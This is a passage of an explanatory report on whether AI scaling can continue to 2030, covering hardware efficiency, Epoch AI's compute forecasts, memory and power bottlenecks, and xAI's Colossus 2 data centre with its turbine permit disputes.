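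The two also differ on 4-bit arithmetic, which Dettmers counts as a gain that manufacturers have already made and Fu counts as one that developers have yet to use in training. Fu's way of counting is more useful for predicting what the next models will do, because a chip feature cannot improve a model until someone trains or runs the model with it.

### Why Dettmers still recommends agents

In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 episode of the MAD Podcast, Dettmers and Fu disagreed about chips but both thought agents were already useful. Fu said agents could now help write kernels, some of the hardest code in his field, if an expert guided them as they would an intern. Nine days earlier, Dettmers had published a guide in which he warned people to use agents or be left behind.

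Dettmers's positions are consistent, because a technology can be close to its limit and still be worth adopting widely. An AI model generated more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. He thinks most of AI's value will come from spreading useful tools through the economy. He also argues that people would still have work even if agents could do any task, because limited chips would keep agents from doing every task at once and someone would have to decide what they worked on.

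His career fits this view too. In August 2024 he gave up research on making models more efficient, which he thought was running into diminishing returns, and started working on coding agents.

### The prediction a year later

Before publishing the essay, Dettmers suggested on Twitter that Google's Gemini might be a sign of a plateau in AI progress. That was wrong, since the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 13 points in the ten months after Gemini 3 Pro came out. His prediction of one or two more years of scaling is harder to judge, because it allowed for progress in 2026 and the two years do not end until December 2027.

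The slowest measured improvement in chips is in compute per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centres' power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Each watt therefore provided about a third more compute each year, a rate at which compute per watt takes nearly two and a half years to double. The estimate covers older chips as well as new ones, so the newest chips may have improved faster.

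Nvidia reports much larger gains for agents. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, compares Nvidia systems running the DeepSeek V4 Pro model on recordings of real coding sessions:

| Newer system | Compared with | Work per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 | Hopper, the generation before Blackwell | Up to 15 times |
| Vera Rubin | GB300 | Up to 30 times |

Koparkar also says that Vera Rubin cuts the cost per token by up to 35 times compared with GB300. These figures are the manufacturer's best cases for one model. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the Vera Rubin results when Nvidia published them in August 2026. Multiplying the two rows to get a 450-fold gain over Hopper would be a mistake, because the best cases may come from different operating conditions.

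Even if the typical gain is only a tenth of the advertised maximum, Vera Rubin does three times as much work per megawatt as GB300. GB300 already had 4-bit arithmetic, so a move to it can't explain the gain. Nvidia credits software and faster connections among the 72 chips in a rack, along with better chips. The gain makes Dettmers's claim that chips would no longer improve "meaningfully" much less relevant to what an agent costs to run. It doesn't refute everything he wrote about hardware, because he had said that improvements to racks were still important.

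Epoch AI has an estimate that doesn't depend on Nvidia's chosen test. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) rates chips on their arithmetic, their memory and the connections between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies this index to chip sales and estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times over the same period, so each unit of arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as before (4.6/2.6 ≈ 1.8).

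This supports Dettmers's view that memory and data movement matter more than advertised FLOP. It also shows that manufacturers are making quick progress on that problem, where he thought little room for improvement was left. But Epoch AI expects growth to slow, and more capacity does not guarantee a surplus. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warned that a compute shortage was probably near, particularly for agents with long contexts.

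### What would settle the matter by the end of 2027

The clearest test would compare chips at the same precision and the same speed for each user, and measure the work done per dollar and per watt. SemiAnalysis runs an open benchmark that covers six types of Nvidia chip spanning four years, and its newer AgentX test uses recorded agent sessions. If independent tests show that Vera Rubin does at least three times as much agent work per dollar as GB300 across a range of models, Dettmers will have been wrong about hardware for agents. A gain of less than about 30% would support him. A result in between would be inconclusive, because people could disagree about what counts as a meaningful improvement.

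Testing his forecast for racks also requires results from the system that follows Vera Rubin. If rack improvements run out by 2027, as he predicts, that system should offer little more work per dollar unless it uses more expensive memory or sacrifices something else.

Model scores would test his conclusion more directly. If the highest score on the capabilities index follows Epoch AI's trend line, it will reach about 183 by the end of 2027. If it stays near 170 instead, that would be good evidence of a slowdown, though investors cutting their spending could also cause a slowdown. If chips stop improving and the highest score still reaches 183, Dettmers will have been right about the hardware but wrong that it limits AI progress so soon.

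## Epoch AI's estimate of how far training can grow by 2030

Even if chips barely improve, a developer can get more compute by buying more of them and running them for longer. In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a study of how far this could go. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would take the record from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to 2 × 10^29. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 itself used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a rudimentary text generator from 2019.

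Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. It considered four possible obstacles: too little electric power, too few chips, too little training data, and latency, the delay that builds up because some training steps must wait for others. For each, it gave a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value.

### Power

An H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, draws 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network nearly double this, and cooling and other overhead add another fifth, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, so the training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP needed about 27 megawatts.

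A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large and would need about 135 gigawatts with the same chips and methods. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this. Chips would do four times as much work per watt by 2030. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which takes about half the energy. Runs would last three times as long, spreading the work over more days. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

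Epoch AI expected the capacity of US data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 going to other computing and 30 left for AI. It guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one training run, which gives 8 gigawatts. Allowing for uncertainty, it widened this estimate to between 2 and 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

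The company would probably have to combine several sites, because Epoch AI expected a single campus to have only 1 to 5 gigawatts. Training can be split between sites because each can process part of a batch of text, and they only need to combine their results at the end of the batch. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre joining the main US data centre hubs. Combining one batch's results would take about 0.11 seconds of signal travel, so a 300-day run would have time for 240 million batches, far more than it needs. The results are also very large, so sending them would require more fibre, but laying it is cheap compared with buying the chips.

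### Chips

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 16 million H100s running for six months at 40% of full speed. If one company can get about a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be nearly 100 million H100s. In 2024 Nvidia expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million.

Epoch AI thought high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would be harder to expand than processor production. Advanced packaging mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Making the processors for 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch AI expected the number of chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year and each year's new chips to be 44% faster than the previous year's.

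In Epoch AI's median projection, one company could use computing power equal to that of 100 million H100 chips for a single training run by 2030, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The projections ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100s, or 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

### Data

A larger model needs more text to learn from. Epoch AI used a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, under which a model should see about 20 tokens for each of its parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the compute for D tokens and D/20 parameters is

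C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The searchable web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates, while the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion. By the formula, 500 trillion tokens would support a run of 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than one pass through the searchable web would provide.

Developers can train on the same text several times, and they can add images and video. Epoch AI guessed that the internet's images and video would add roughly another 400 trillion tokens. But much of the web is not useful for training, and one well-known filter removes about 85% of it. Because of these uncertainties, Epoch AI's estimate ranged from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

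The estimate left out synthetic data, which is generated by models. Epoch AI thought synthetic data might remove the limit, but generating it could take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the compute needed for a run.

### Latency

A model's layers have to run in order, and each update to its parameters has to finish before the next begins. Extra chips don't shorten this sequence. Developers can use more text for each update, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the update very little.

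A model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 14 quadrillion tokens with 60 million tokens per update, would need about 230 million updates. Finishing in nine months would leave a tenth of a second for each update. Epoch AI calculated that the chips of 2024 could not have passed information through such a model and back much faster than this, and that the run would use 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Slower links between servers would lower this limit and more tokens per update would raise it, so Epoch AI gave a final range of 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP.

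### Which limit comes first

| Limit | What one run could have by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Nine months of updates in sequence | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. It also thought power supply would be easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power plants and very few can make advanced chips.

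Only the latency range lies entirely above 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Power, chips or data could each prevent a training run of that size if its limit fell near the low end of its range, so Epoch AI called such a run likely rather than certain.

### From one gigawatt to a training run

The same conversion with a 2026 chip shows how far the industry has to go. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips draws roughly 150 kilowatts, including its share of the network's power, and each chip can do about 5 × 10^15 FLOP a second in 8-bit arithmetic.

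| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1 gigawatt of IT power ÷ 150 kilowatts | About 6,670 |
| Chips | 6,670 × 72 | About 480,000 |
| Full speed | 480,000 × 5 × 10^15 | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP a second |
| Speed at 40% utilisation | 2.4 × 10^21 × 0.4 | 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP a second |
| Over 100 days | 9.6 × 10^20 × 8.64 million seconds | 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

This is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known AI data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents on roughly the same power, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

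One gigawatt for 100 days is therefore enough for a training run about 400 times as large as GPT-4's. A company would need about 24 gigawatts to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Over seven months, roughly the length Epoch AI assumed, it would need about 11 gigawatts, or 13 with cooling.

At today's efficiency, the run would need 13 gigawatts, a little over twice the 6 gigawatts in the forecast, so the forecast depends on chips doing about twice as much work per watt by 2030. Compute per watt in OpenAI's data centres has recently grown by about a third each year, and at that rate the improvement would take a little under three years. If Dettmers were right and efficiency stopped improving now, the run would still need 13 gigawatts, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the supply but well inside its range.

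### What Epoch AI changed in 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, again concluded that training could keep growing until the end of the decade. It projected that training compute would grow by a factor of four to five each year, and that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models of 2025. A run 1,000 times as large as the largest known run of 2025 would use 5 × 10^29 FLOP, two and a half times the earlier figure. The computers for it would cost about $200 billion.

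Epoch AI's main change was to include synthetic data, because by 2025 developers were training reasoning models on solutions the models had produced themselves. It now expected that human-written text might run out before 2030, but that developers could keep using more compute anyway.

Epoch AI also compared the growth of training runs with that of the world's AI computing capacity, which it expected to grow only about 2.3-fold a year. Training runs could grow faster than capacity for a while because the largest ones used only about 2.5% of it while they were running.

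Epoch AI said that trends in compute could not show when AGI would arrive, because nobody knew how much compute AGI would take. Its example of something that larger models had not yet got better at was proving a substantial new theorem without help, which models were doing by mid-2026.

### The largest runs so far

The next table compares some large runs with fourfold yearly growth from the August 2024 record. The estimates come from several Epoch AI pages.

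| Released | Model | Estimated FLOP | Fourfold trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | Over 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was still the largest known training run in September 2026. Its training compute was nearly three times the trend level when it came out, but by December 2026 the trend had risen to about 1.3 × 10^27.

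Nobody outside the companies knows whether a run that large has taken place. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there has been little data on the leading companies' models since early 2025. For some models, Epoch AI can only estimate training compute from benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used to test whether more compute leads to better scores. Outside guesses based on how many chips the companies had put the largest models of spring 2026 at around 10^27 FLOP.

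If those guesses are right, threefold growth a year would be enough for the largest run to reach 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. If Grok 4 is still the record, growth would have to be about 4.5-fold a year.

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year. It expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, because a company planning a longer run would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth becomes about 3.6-fold (5/1.4).

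### Chip supply, memory and packaging

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the number of chips would grow 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year and their speed 1.44-fold, which implied that total computing power would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold. Actual growth has been slightly above the middle of that range.

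The chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s. If that capacity grows 2.3-fold a year, it will reach about a billion by the end of 2030. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would then need less than 2% of the world's chips.

Even if each watt provides a third more compute every year, a billion H100-equivalents would need roughly 150 to 200 gigawatts, several times what Epoch AI expected all US AI data centres to have. So power could still be the first limit by 2030, as Epoch AI predicted, because there might not be enough of it to run all the chips.

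In 2026, however, the most obvious shortage is memory. Packaging was the first bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025, and Epoch AI found that it began to ease as TSMC expanded. Memory's share of chip designers' spending on components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI.

AI chipmakers cannot solve this by outbidding other buyers of high-bandwidth memory, because there are few other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. They could get many more processors if they had the memory to go with them.

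Memory makers can switch production lines from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, but this leaves less memory for phones and computers. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes the resulting shortages across several industries. By August 2026, manufacturers had reportedly sold their capacity for 2027 (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*).

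In July the chief executive of SK Hynix, a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, said that 2027 would be the worst year of the memory shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October the company said the shortage would last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this and sign long contracts. Howell also warns that manufacturers could build too much, and fear of this may make them build more slowly.

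A shortage means customers want more than they can get at current prices, which can happen even while supply is growing quickly. Shipments of Google's own AI chips, for example, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The memory shortage is good evidence that AI companies would grow faster if they could, but weaker evidence that growth will fall below the 2.3-fold a year Epoch AI expected.

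### Longer construction times

Epoch AI has published a strong objection to its own forecast. In a 2025 newsletter essay, Epoch AI argued that the growth of companies' total compute would soon slow, because larger projects take longer to build:

| Value of a company's compute | What it has to wait for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
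| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year of construction. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors are more likely to pay for one step, see what it earns, and then decide on the next than to pay for everything at once. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in 2024, investors and chip makers did not take the figure seriously. If investors do pay in steps, each added year of construction also delays their next decision.

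OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay it until around 2035. It said the effect of these waits could be about half as strong. It also thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of their chips.

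The slowdown had not appeared in data centres by late 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. The essay's example of a long wait was Meta's Hyperion data centre, which was expected to be completed in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

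The argument about construction times fits memory chips much better. A memory factory takes four or five years to plan and build, so one started in response to the 2026 surge in demand would not be ready until about 2030, when SK Hynix expects the shortage to end. Epoch AI may therefore have been right that construction times would slow growth, though the delay seems more likely to come from factories than from data centres.

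### Whether investors will keep paying

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast estimated what was technically possible and left open whether anyone would pay for it. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, the 16 million needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost roughly $800 billion. Chip performance per dollar has been growing by about 49% a year, and four more years of that growth would cut the cost to about $160 billion. Buildings and power equipment will not get cheaper as quickly, so Epoch AI's later figure of $200 billion seems reasonable.

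The company would own the chips afterwards and could use them to serve customers, so only part of this is the cost of one model. Investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that by the third quarter Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together be investing more than their businesses brought in. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

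The leading developers can still increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, total investment would have to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI is by then speeding up the whole economy.

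Epoch AI answers doubts about funding by pointing to the size of the potential return. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so an AI that could do even a small part of their work would justify trillions in investment. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that a new model earning more than $20 billion in its first year might convince investors. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

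This reply assumes that AI will be able to replace a good deal of labour, which sceptics deny. If agents stay too unreliable to work without close supervision, revenue will probably stop growing long before it can pay for a $200 billion cluster. The limit on investment therefore depends on how well agents do at work, so the workplace tests of 2026 are as relevant to it as any figure about chips.

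### Feasible runs that nobody has carried out

Companies have so far trained models with much less compute than they could have used. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running them all for 100 days at 40% of full speed would have provided about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 20 times as much as Grok 4's training run used. Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 assumes that a company could use 80% of its chips for its largest run.

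A company may instead use its chips to serve customers, run experiments and improve its models in ways that take less compute, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. The 2030 run may therefore not happen even if the power, chips and money are available.

A smaller run would not necessarily mean a weaker model, however, as GPT-5's scores suggest.

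## Colossus 2 and the supply of electricity

Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before chips did. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows what a company may have to do to get its first gigawatt. Elon Musk's xAI built it to train the chatbot Grok. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has since bought xAI and made it part of a division called SpaceXAI, which shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

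In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. By November Anthropic's New Carlisle site was slightly ahead at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The order could be wrong, because Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 megawatts.

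Running at full load all year, the computers at Colossus 2 would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours of electricity (946 megawatts × 8,760 hours), not counting their cooling. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The computers at this site could therefore use 1.7% as much.

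### Turbines first, the grid later

xAI began clearing land in February 2025. The grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule, so it brought in portable gas turbines, as Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reports. Most of them stand in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and send their electricity back to Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that the company may have chosen Mississippi because it could get approval there faster. Satellite images and SpaceX's own filings give a rough timeline:

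| Date | IT power | Capital cost | New computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion | First 110,000 chips |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion | Another 110,000 |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | At least 220,000 more |
| Early 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion | A third building |

xAI took about 16 months to get from clearing land to nearly a gigawatt. By July 2026, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines in Southaven, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged. Together they could produce about 1,775 megawatts, which rivals the state's largest power plants. The site needs more than its computers' 946 megawatts because cooling takes a share, and because a site that doesn't have the grid to fall back on needs spare turbines.

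SpaceXAI also installed batteries. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks, each the size of a shipping container, in a July satellite image. Batteries can smooth out the large, sudden changes in demand that occur when thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, though they don't generate electricity. They could also let the campus disconnect from the grid for four hours when the local utility is short of power, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). Neither SpaceXAI nor Tesla has published the system's capacity. If each Megapack holds 3.9 megawatt-hours, as one common model does, all 720 could supply about 700 megawatts for four hours.

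Colossus 2 had been running for about a year, mainly on its own turbines, when Musk announced on 29 November 2026 that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, was connecting it to the grid at 500 kilovolts. He said this would add almost a gigawatt. TVA publicly welcomed SpaceX but gave no figure. Its last documented approval was for something above 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), so the site may not get the full amount at once.

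### Permits and local objections

The company could move this fast partly because it started the turbines without air permits. Rozier reports in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven* that Mississippi officials had told xAI it didn't need permits for 27 generators because they were "temporary" and "mobile". Lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that federal law has no such exemption. The Environmental Protection Agency also ruled that turbines like these need permits before they run. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says drone footage showed xAI's turbines running nearly two weeks after that ruling.

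Wittenberg (2026) reports in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* that the state issued a Clean Air Act permit in March 2026 for the site to generate its own power, a week after an xAI official had discussed the project at the White House. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April over the 27 turbines, which it said still lacked the required permits. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security.

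People nearby complain mostly about noise and pollution. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant with her husband and children, told Gaffney that its drone keeps the children awake and that she doesn't think the family could afford to move. The plant had 59 turbines without permits, according to a July report. *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* (Morales, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of them emit 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides and 22 tons of formaldehyde a year.

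The threatened fines are too small to change the company's plans. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). Cleanview, an energy-data firm, estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or $26 million to $31 million a day for Colossus 2. The fine would be less than half a percent of that. Even if a court charged it separately for each of the 27 turbines, the total would be little more than a tenth of the daily revenue. A court order to switch the turbines off would be a much bigger threat.

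Voters may matter more than fines. Harress's *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (2026) reports that communities across the United States overwhelmingly rejected data centre projects in the elections of 3 November 2026. Many people worry about their electricity bills. ThinkTennessee's *Powering the Boom* (2026) reports that data centres in TVA's region use 7.2 times as much electricity as five years ago, and that households are seeing the largest increases in electricity costs. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) notes that TVA has not explained who will pay for serving Colossus 2. Opposition had not deterred Musk, who announced two more data centres for Southaven a few days before the vote, but a company less willing to face lawsuits might have built elsewhere.

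### Why enough electricity can still fail to arrive

The United States uses more than 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so Colossus 2's computers would add about 0.2%. The difficulty is delivering a gigawatt to one place at every hour, including when demand is highest.

Utilities have to build for peak demand. A region might have power plants that can supply 20 gigawatts, and customers who use 12 gigawatts on average but 19 on the hottest afternoon of the year. The region could easily supply a one-gigawatt data centre in a typical hour, but on that afternoon the data centre would use all the remaining capacity, leaving no reserve if a plant broke down. If the data centre could disconnect from the grid for the few dozen hours of highest demand each year, the region could serve it without building another plant. Batteries like those at Colossus 2 are valuable for this reason, though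 a heatwave can last longer than the four hours they can supply.

The electricity also has to reach the site. Before a utility connects a large customer, engineers study whether its demand would overload lines or substations elsewhere, and applicants wait in a queue. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, which makes the queue longer for everybody. If the study finds that a line or substation would be overloaded, the utility has to reinforce it. A data centre takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or a new substation takes roughly twice as long, according to *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026). The large transformers that change the voltage between the line and the site are also in short supply.

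A company can avoid the queue by generating its own power, as xAI did, but then it needs turbines and a gas pipeline. Makers of large turbines have years of orders waiting. The turbines in Southaven average about 26 megawatts each, far smaller than those in an ordinary gas power plant. Small portable turbines are easier to get quickly, but they usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity.

Other developers are planning to do the same. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposals of 2025 were campuses of several gigawatts, planned with their own off-grid power supply. Regulators have also made it easier to buy power directly from a plant. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), in December 2025 the federal energy regulator ordered PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, to write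 clear rules for data centres located at power plants.

### The International Energy Agency's projection

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That is about twice the 2025 figure and about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency also expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

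The world as a whole can manage this demand, but it is concentrated in a few places. O'Sullivan reports that 93 large AI sites under construction will need about 50 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of Great Britain. In several major markets, the announced data centres would need more power than the local system supplies at its peak. In the UK, 140 proposed schemes could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Companies will not build all of these, so adding up proposals exaggerates the shortage.

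The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and gas. Yet the IEA's outlook for 2030 stayed close to the one it published in 2025, because it expects bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains, according to its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). This nearly unchanged outlook may be the best evidence for the sceptics, but the bottlenecks include equipment such as chips as well as power, so they don't all support the claim that electricity will run short.

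The projection also implies that AI's power use will grow more slowly than it has recently. The agency expects data centres to add 120 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the decade, more than three quarters of it for AI servers. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Adding 90 gigawatts would bring that to 120, or growth of about a third a year. Epoch AI estimates that their power needs have recently been roughly doubling every year. If compute per watt also rises by a third a year, total compute would still grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with the 2.3-fold that Epoch AI forecast.

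### The power bill and the cost of chips

Many people who follow the industry think a power shortage will delay data centres but not stop them, because electricity is a small part of their cost. One gigawatt for a year is 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which costs about $0.9 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt, most of it for chips and the equipment around them. Spread over five years, this comes to $7.6 billion a year, before interest and staff. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity is about a tenth of the total cost, or about 14% if cooling and other overhead add 40% to the computers' electricity use. Doubling that price would raise the total cost by only 10% to 14%.

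Delay can cost a company much more than expensive electricity does. Cleanview estimates that a gigawatt data centre that opens six months late loses $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue. Paying three times the normal price for electricity adds about $1.8 billion a year. Not all of that lost revenue would be profit, but chips that sit in a warehouse also lose value as better ones come out. It therefore makes sense for a company to buy expensive power now and cheaper power later.

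The electricity bill is even smaller compared with rental prices. In June 2026 Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack, their electricity would cost around $16 million a month at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, or less than 2% of the rent. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At the same electricity price, eight days of that spending would buy a gigawatt of electricity for a year.

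### Is America's power problem overstated?

Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* challenged the common view. AI uses only a few percent of US electricity, by Epoch AI's estimate, while air conditioning uses 12% and lighting 8%. The International Energy Agency's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that total US consumption will grow by close to 2% a year until 2030. This is more than twice the rate of the past decade, but a rich country can build power plants at that pace.

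Jonathan Koomey, who has studied data centres' energy use for many years, saw no explosive growth in national electricity demand and therefore told The Atlantic, in *The False AI Energy Crisis*, "It is not a crisis." *The Rise of AI*, from the think tank National Center for Energy Analytics, forecasts much higher demand but says the country could technically build enough gas production, pipelines and power stations. It describes the main obstacles as "institutional and regulatory".

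The best reply is that a developer needs electricity at a particular site, and national averages don't show whether it is available there. A surplus in one state doesn't help a site in another if no line connects them, and a regulatory obstacle can delay a project for as long as a missing transformer can. Colossus 2 also depended on a stock of portable turbines, a state willing to treat them as mobile, and a federal government that took the company's side in court. Fifty companies may not all be able to secure these conditions at once.

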